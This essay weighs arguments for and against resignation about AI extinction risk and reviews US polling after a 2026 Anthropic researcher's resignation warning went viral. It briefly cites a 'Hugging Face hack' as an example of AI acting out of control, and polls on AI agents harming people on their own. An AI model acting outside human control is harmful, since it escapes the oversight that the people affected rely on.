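The best argument for resignation holds even if nothing is fated. Marta is one of eight billion people, and nothing she writes is likely to affect what a few companies and governments do. But worrying certainly takes up her time. An hour a day for ten years comes to 3,650 hours, or about 228 waking days, and some members of PauseAI lost sleep and appetite as well. People also generally admire those who accept what they can't change. The Stoics recommended this, and a well-known prayer asks for the serenity to do it.

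McKinnon, who argues against despair, grants part of this. She thinks people are better off abandoning an impossible hope, such as living forever, and that despair is tragic only when they wrongly judge something valuable to be out of reach. But Chrysippus, himself a Stoic, rejected the idle argument, and the prayer also asks for the courage to change what one can. Acceptance is wise only when something can't be changed, so Marta can't use the wisdom of acceptance to show that AI catastrophe can't be prevented.

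A person can also stop worrying about AI catastrophe while still working to prevent it. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) describes trying for 25 years to save the world from superintelligent AI, then giving up the idea of doing it alone. He still writes to his representatives, and points out that many people working together saved the ozone layer and reduced acid rain. Someone replied that if nothing he does matters, giving up doesn't matter either, so he may as well keep taking steps in the right direction. But campaigning takes time that a person could spend with their children.

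### Eight lives

The usual answer to "my influence is tiny" is to multiply it by what is at stake. Suppose that ten million people campaign for a treaty and that together they lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The average campaigner has then lowered it by

0.01 / 10,000,000 = 1 in a billion.

With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of averting their deaths is worth

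8,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8 lives.

If someone spends 400 evenings campaigning, that works out to one life saved for every 50 evenings, which most people would think well spent. Yudkowsky proposed counting log odds to counter the same discouragement, but this calculation needs only ordinary probabilities.

Dividing the effect equally is reasonable even though most letters surely change nothing. One letter may persuade a legislator, and a writer who doesn't know which it will be has a small chance of having written it. McKinnon makes a similar argument about carbon emissions, using an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A victim is wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current by an amount seemingly too small to feel. With every switch off he feels nothing, and with every switch on he is in agony, so at least one switch must make a difference he can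 feel. Nobody flipping a switch can be sure that theirs isn't the one.

The comparison fails at one point, because everyone knows that the machine hurts when all the switches are on, and global warming shows that emissions add up, but nobody has yet seen whether ten million people can get governments to agree a treaty that works. The calculation is therefore a reply to someone who thinks her own share is too small to matter, but not to a strict fatalist, who thinks that everyone's efforts together would achieve nothing.

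A more general objection is that the probability is invented. Nobody has measured what ten million campaigners would achieve, and other guesses give very different results.

| Effect of ten million campaigners on the risk | Expected lives saved by each |
|---|---|
| Lower it by 1 percentage point | 8 |
| Lower it by 0.001 points | 0.008 |
| 51% chance of lowering it by 1 point, 49% chance of raising it by 1 point | 0.16 |
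| No effect | 0 |

The third row is plausible, because a campaign could slow the more careful companies while careless ones carried on. If a campaign were slightly more likely to do harm than good, the expected number would be negative.

The other objection is that tiny chances of huge stakes can justify almost anything. If a stranger says he will avert extinction in exchange for your savings, and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance he is telling the truth, then by the same arithmetic, paying him would save eight lives on average. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. This reasoning could justify both joining a campaign to ban superintelligence and joining a company racing to build it first, since people in both camps believe they are lowering the risk.

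If we ignored very small probabilities altogether, nobody should vote in a national election for the sake of its result. It is better to look at why the probability is small. A voter's chance of deciding an election is tiny because many people share an influence that certainly exists, whereas the stranger's chance of saving the world is tiny because his story is almost certainly false. Campaigning on AI falls between these cases, since public pressure has changed many laws but none of this kind. The eight lives therefore show that having little influence isn't enough reason to give up, but not that Marta must campaign, particularly if she could spend the same evenings on work with better evidence behind it.

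### False, or only harmful?

People who argue against resignation often say that it does damage, but that doesn't show it is mistaken, just as a prognosis can depress a patient and still be correct. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, admits that he is drawn to beliefs about AI because of the type of person they would make him, and warns that the world doesn't respond to the impression people want to give. Nguyen, in *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, says that despair can be an accurate response when people lack the power to act, even if it also makes them less likely to act. Nguyen thinks it can be unjust to tell young activists to be hopeful for the sake of the cause, because this asks them to suppress a feeling that fits the facts.

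In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (25 November 2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argues that resignation is mistaken. He says that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet treat it as one of the most important issues. If the public did, he argues, politicians would act, because they fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. He also thinks the American government could easily stop a race to superintelligence, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and the computers it requires cost tens of billions of dollars, come from a handful of factories and sit in known locations. He thinks a treaty with China would be much easier if China also thought the race too dangerous. If it didn't, he suggests persuasion, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage.

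The part about factories and buildings is strong evidence against the claim that no group can change the outcome. It also counters the comparison with printing presses. The part about politics is more speculative. Few voters in *The Argument*'s poll ranked AI among their top issues, and the pessimistic statement in the three-country experiment soon lost its effect. Wiblin plausibly expects future incidents to raise concern suddenly, but that concern may also fall. Sabotage could start a conflict that a government would want to avoid at least as much as an AI race. So Wiblin gives good reason to think that a catastrophe is preventable, but less reason to think that people will prevent it. He calls one person's effect "modest" without estimating it.

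In *Down with AI doom* (2026), Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, argues against a different sort of powerlessness, the idea that technology simply arrives and society adapts. She objects that this idea hides the people who decide and makes a choice look inevitable. In a British survey by her institute, 70 percent of respondents said they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI. She points to copyright lawsuits, marches against data centres and tens of thousands of letters to members of parliament as signs that people can still push back.

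Barnett and colleagues could agree with Devlin that AI's spread, unlike the weather, results from people's choices, but reply that competition makes those choices predictable. Drivers choose to join a traffic jam, for example, but no single driver can end it. Devlin's examples show people resisting but not yet winning, and they concern everyday AI rather than extinction. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) similarly accuses technology leaders of promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. They may well gain from this belief, but it could still be true.

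Another argument, from a 2026 online debate about AI risk, is mainly that resignation does harm. Someone had compared people worried about AI to Native Americans facing European settlers. An essayist replied that Native Americans had no control over the settlers' intentions, whereas humans are building AI and can still decide how. The essayist also argued that defeatist language makes effort seem futile, which weakens public pressure and leaves companies with less oversight. The point about who is building AI is relevant to whether resignation is mistaken, though it is open to the same reply as Devlin's. The claim about language is still an untested prediction. Even if it is true, it would be a reason not to spread resignation without showing that resignation is mistaken.

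In one case, resignation is both harmful and mistaken, because it can bring about the failure it predicts. McKinnon gives the example of a woman at the edge of a crevasse who is more likely to clear it if she believes she can. Similarly, suppose that a treaty will pass if three million people campaign for it, and four million are willing to, but two million of them decide that it is hopeless. The other two million campaign and fail. Those who stayed at home correctly predicted the failure, but they were wrong that no group could have prevented it, because the campaign would have had enough people if they had joined.

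Marta may be one of those two million, or she may be right. Her resignation would be reasonable if she had grounds for thinking that the risk would stay at 60 percent even under an enforced treaty, as Owen has for his estimate, and if she were willing to change her mind. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) makes a similar suggestion to people at the other extreme, that they seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still feels much as it did in mid-2025. Marta could set a test of her own, such as deciding to write the letter again if the United States and China agree to inspect each other's largest data centres.

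## What happened when an extinction warning reached a mass audience in September 2026?

After a warning that AI could kill everyone reached a mass audience in September 2026, most Americans polled said they were worried and wanted AI development to slow down. This is some evidence against the idea that frightening people about AI makes them give up or stop listening. The evidence is limited because pollsters had asked few of the same questions shortly beforehand and interviewed different people each time.

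### Seven posts

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. In seven posts he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before he would have received his shares, so he no longer gained anything by making the company's products sound powerful.

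Fortune (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can account for several, so fewer people than that saw the posts. The posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post drew 6.1 million views.

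Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He also said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He then published a long essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it.

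American politicians of both parties responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and testing. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. President Trump played down the danger and opposed a slowdown, which he thought would help China. Being alarmed did not commit a politician to any remedy, as Cruz's remark about preferring American killer robots shows.

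### Why this warning spread

Coxon was repeating what better-known people had already said. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or joint statements since 2023, from Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

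Lichtenberg thinks the public had changed more than the message had. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, few people had an opinion about data centres. In February and March 2026 several pollsters found that most Americans had turned against data centres, and by September 77 percent told Reuters/Ipsos they were worried about higher electricity prices. People already angry with AI companies may be more willing to share a post accusing those companies of recklessness.

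This is plausible, but the polls don't connect the two subjects. In March Quinnipiac University asked people who opposed a data centre in their community about three possible reasons. Electricity costs mattered to 72 percent, water use to 64 percent and noise to 41 percent, but the list did not include any danger from the AI itself. Opposition to a local data centre also rose much less than the audience for warnings did. It was 65 percent in that March poll and at least 71 percent in other polls by September. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic safety researcher, resigned with a warning that the world was "in peril". Lichtenberg says Sharma's letter drew about a million views in two days, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* puts the figure above seven million. Even on the higher figure, Coxon's audience was more than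 20 times as large.

A small change in attitudes can produce a jump of that size, however, because people who share a post prompt others to share it. If each sharer prompts an average of r more, and r is below 1, then

total sharers for each person who starts = 1 / (1 − r).

When r is 0.90 the total is 10, and when r is 0.995 it is 200. So a post can spread 20 times as far when people are only about a tenth more willing to share it. Lichtenberg also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it themselves. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so the view count is no evidence that Coxon was right. It is also a poor measure of how many minds he changed.

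Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests other reasons. The Hugging Face hack had recently given people a concrete example of AI out of control. Coxon also spoke with the confidence of an insider, and one of Anthropic's leaders quickly backed him. The hack had also made catastrophe more believable to the August focus groups.

All this counts against one version of the 2025 view that extinction messages cannot engage the public. Coxon showed that an extinction warning can attract enormous attention if it comes from the right person at the right moment. But extinction messages came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, and that ranking may still hold. In late September, Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so on their own, by 52 percent to 33. The hundred million views also don't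 show that a movement formed, because nobody counted how many viewers went on to write a letter, join a group or change a vote.

### What defensive reactions would look like in a poll

If most people had responded with fear control, pollsters should have found concern falling, more people dismissing the warnings and fewer taking an interest in remedies. On Witte's account, Coxon's posts were likely to have that effect, because they described an extreme threat and gave the public almost nothing to do about it. Forlini complained that Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change. Coxon did appeal to researchers at the companies, asking whether they should put their heads down for the fatalist's reason that "it's happening anyway".

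By the time polling began, other people had proposed remedies. Amodei had called for a slowdown, Sanders wanted a pause, and people on social media were urging one another to phone their legislators. The polls therefore show how the public reacted to a frightening warning accompanied by several remedies, the combination that both Witte and her critics expect to work best.

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September and found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll of 18 to 21 September. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age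 Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes the poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published on 8 October.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
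| Politico, 13–15 September | Pause development because AI is already "good enough", or continue for the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| CBS News, published 18 September | What should happen to AI development? | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so or not at all 25% |
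| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | What should American AI companies do? | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

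People had not lost interest in remedies. Since 73 percent of adults were concerned about human survival and 77 percent wanted companies to stop or slow down, at least half of adults must have held both views. Safety standards were the mildest remedy, and only 14 percent of adults opposed them or had no opinion, so at most about one in five concerned adults (14 / 73) failed to support them. More people than that may have been resigned, since someone can support standards that they expect to fail.

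In the Politico poll, 26 percent of people thought that AI leaders talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, though some of them may also think the warnings are true. About half thought the leaders meant it, which is surprising because Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Nobody had published results for the same question from before the resignation, so there is no way to tell whether dismissal of the warnings rose.

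Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the 17 percent who chose "almost certain" quite fatalistic. That confuses a high p(doom) with fatalism, and some of them may have meant only that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity.

### Did concern rise or fall?

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which interviewed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. In that poll's release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 55 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53 percent in September. The share who expected more good than harm was 34 percent both times. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the change is roughly 4.7 points, so the two-point fall could easily be chance. By contrast,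 the share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before most Americans could have heard of Coxon.

Fear control would predict a fall, and this one is small. But the question, like Pew's, is about daily life, so answers could stay level while fear of extinction rose or fell substantially.

Other comparisons between polls are misleading. In March 80 percent were concerned "about AI", and in September 73 percent were concerned that it could threaten human survival, but these were different questions, so the figures don't show a seven-point fall. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent held that view in May. AP-NORC found 64 percent in October, but that doesn't show a fall either. Pew had found 63 percent in February, so the warning could seem to have calmed people, alarmed them or had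 no effect, depending on which polls are compared.

September's 73 percent is not comparable to the 46 percent who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", because "potentially threaten" survival is a much broader phrase. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does compare that concern over time. It reports a rise from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent among liberals, while the figure for conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Those figures span three years of news, so they can't show how much one man's posts contributed.

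Conservatives' lower concern could be a defense against fear, but they may equally have followed Trump, who dismissed the warnings, or distrusted the regulation that liberals proposed. The parties also differed before September. In March, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. After the resignation, YouGov found nearly the same gap in how serious they thought the risks were. Even so, 60 percent of Trump's voters told Public First that the risk of AI destroying humanity was at least moderate, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's.

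YouGov's report on its 18–21 September poll described American concern as "rising quickly". *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which YouGov published after the warnings, reached a similar conclusion. Together with Quinnipiac's unchanged figures, these reports make a large national fall in concern unlikely, though a small fall among some people is possible.

### Carrying on as usual

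Most of the 73 percent who told a telephone interviewer that the danger concerned them presumably went to work the next morning. Calling this denial means accusing them of not believing their own answer, on the grounds that nobody who really thought AI might kill their children would carry on as usual. Testing that accusation requires asking what a sincere believer would do differently.

Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). An American man of about 60 already has roughly that risk of dying from any cause, and nobody thinks he is in denial because he goes to work and plans holidays. They might if he refused to see a doctor about chest pains, because going would be easy and could save him. So going to work is weak evidence of denial about AI, and failing to take an easy and useful step would be better evidence.

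For a healthy ten-year-old, a 1 percent risk of dying each year would be nearly a hundred times the normal figure. A parent who learned of a medical risk that high would drop everything to go to a hospital, but with AI there is nowhere obvious to go. Forlini, who covers AI, describes how Coxon's posts reached a group chat of reporters who don't. One of them, who writes about arts and culture, asked her about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". The friend was asking for response efficacy, meaning something she could do that would work, rather than denying or avoiding the danger. Forlini did not have a good answer.

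People do act on AI when they have something specific to act on. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the tracking group Data Center Watch. They had planning meetings to attend and votes to influence. Perhaps few of them were thinking about extinction, but their success suggests that Americans are not too apathetic about AI to turn up. People in the industry who believe the warnings disagree about what they should do. Coxon resigned, while Hubinger and Amodei, who accept most of what he said, stayed at Anthropic, where each could say he is working to reduce the danger.

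Other people may believe the warning but care more about something else, like the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. In their poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. YouGov found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did. People have gone to work under the threat of nuclear war for decades, and someone with several worries can reasonably attend to the most immediate one first.

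Poll answers can also be shallower than they sound. When given two options, 48 percent of Americans wanted to pause AI development. About two weeks later, when given four options, only 30 percent wanted to stop it, and the largest group chose to slow it down. Some people may have changed their minds in between, but many of the 48 percent probably wanted something milder than a pause and chose the closest answer available. Someone who says they are "somewhat concerned" about human survival may have barely thought about it. An opinion like that doesn't affect behaviour, and the person has no real worry to deny.

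Shallow answers also make it hard to interpret a poll published days before the November midterm elections. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Voters who acted on that opposition might have to abandon their party.

Some respondents were frustrated rather than resigned. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want". Her complaint makes sense only if she thinks another president could do better, though she sounds hopeless about this one.

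### One person's reaction

Separate polls of different people show how the totals changed but give little information about who changed their minds. A fall from 55 to 53 percent in the share expecting more harm than good could mean that only 2 percent of the public changed their minds, or that as many as 92 percent did, with 47 percent ceasing to expect harm and 45 percent starting to. The true figure is surely nearer the bottom of that range. Even so, if 10 percent had recoiled from Coxon's warning and 8 percent had taken it to heart, the polls would show the same totals.

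As in the experiments, people who avoid the subject may be missing from the polls, because someone like Daniel may hang up on a pollster who raises it. Some of those who answered may not have heard of Coxon. Those who had heard of him probably followed the news more closely, and may have been more worried, even before he wrote anything.

Interviewing the same people before and after the resignation would remove much of this uncertainty. The Annenberg researchers had already questioned one group twice by the end of July 2026, weeks before it happened. A third interview with them could show how many became more worried about AI, how many became less worried, and whether those who became less worried had been the most frightened in the summer.
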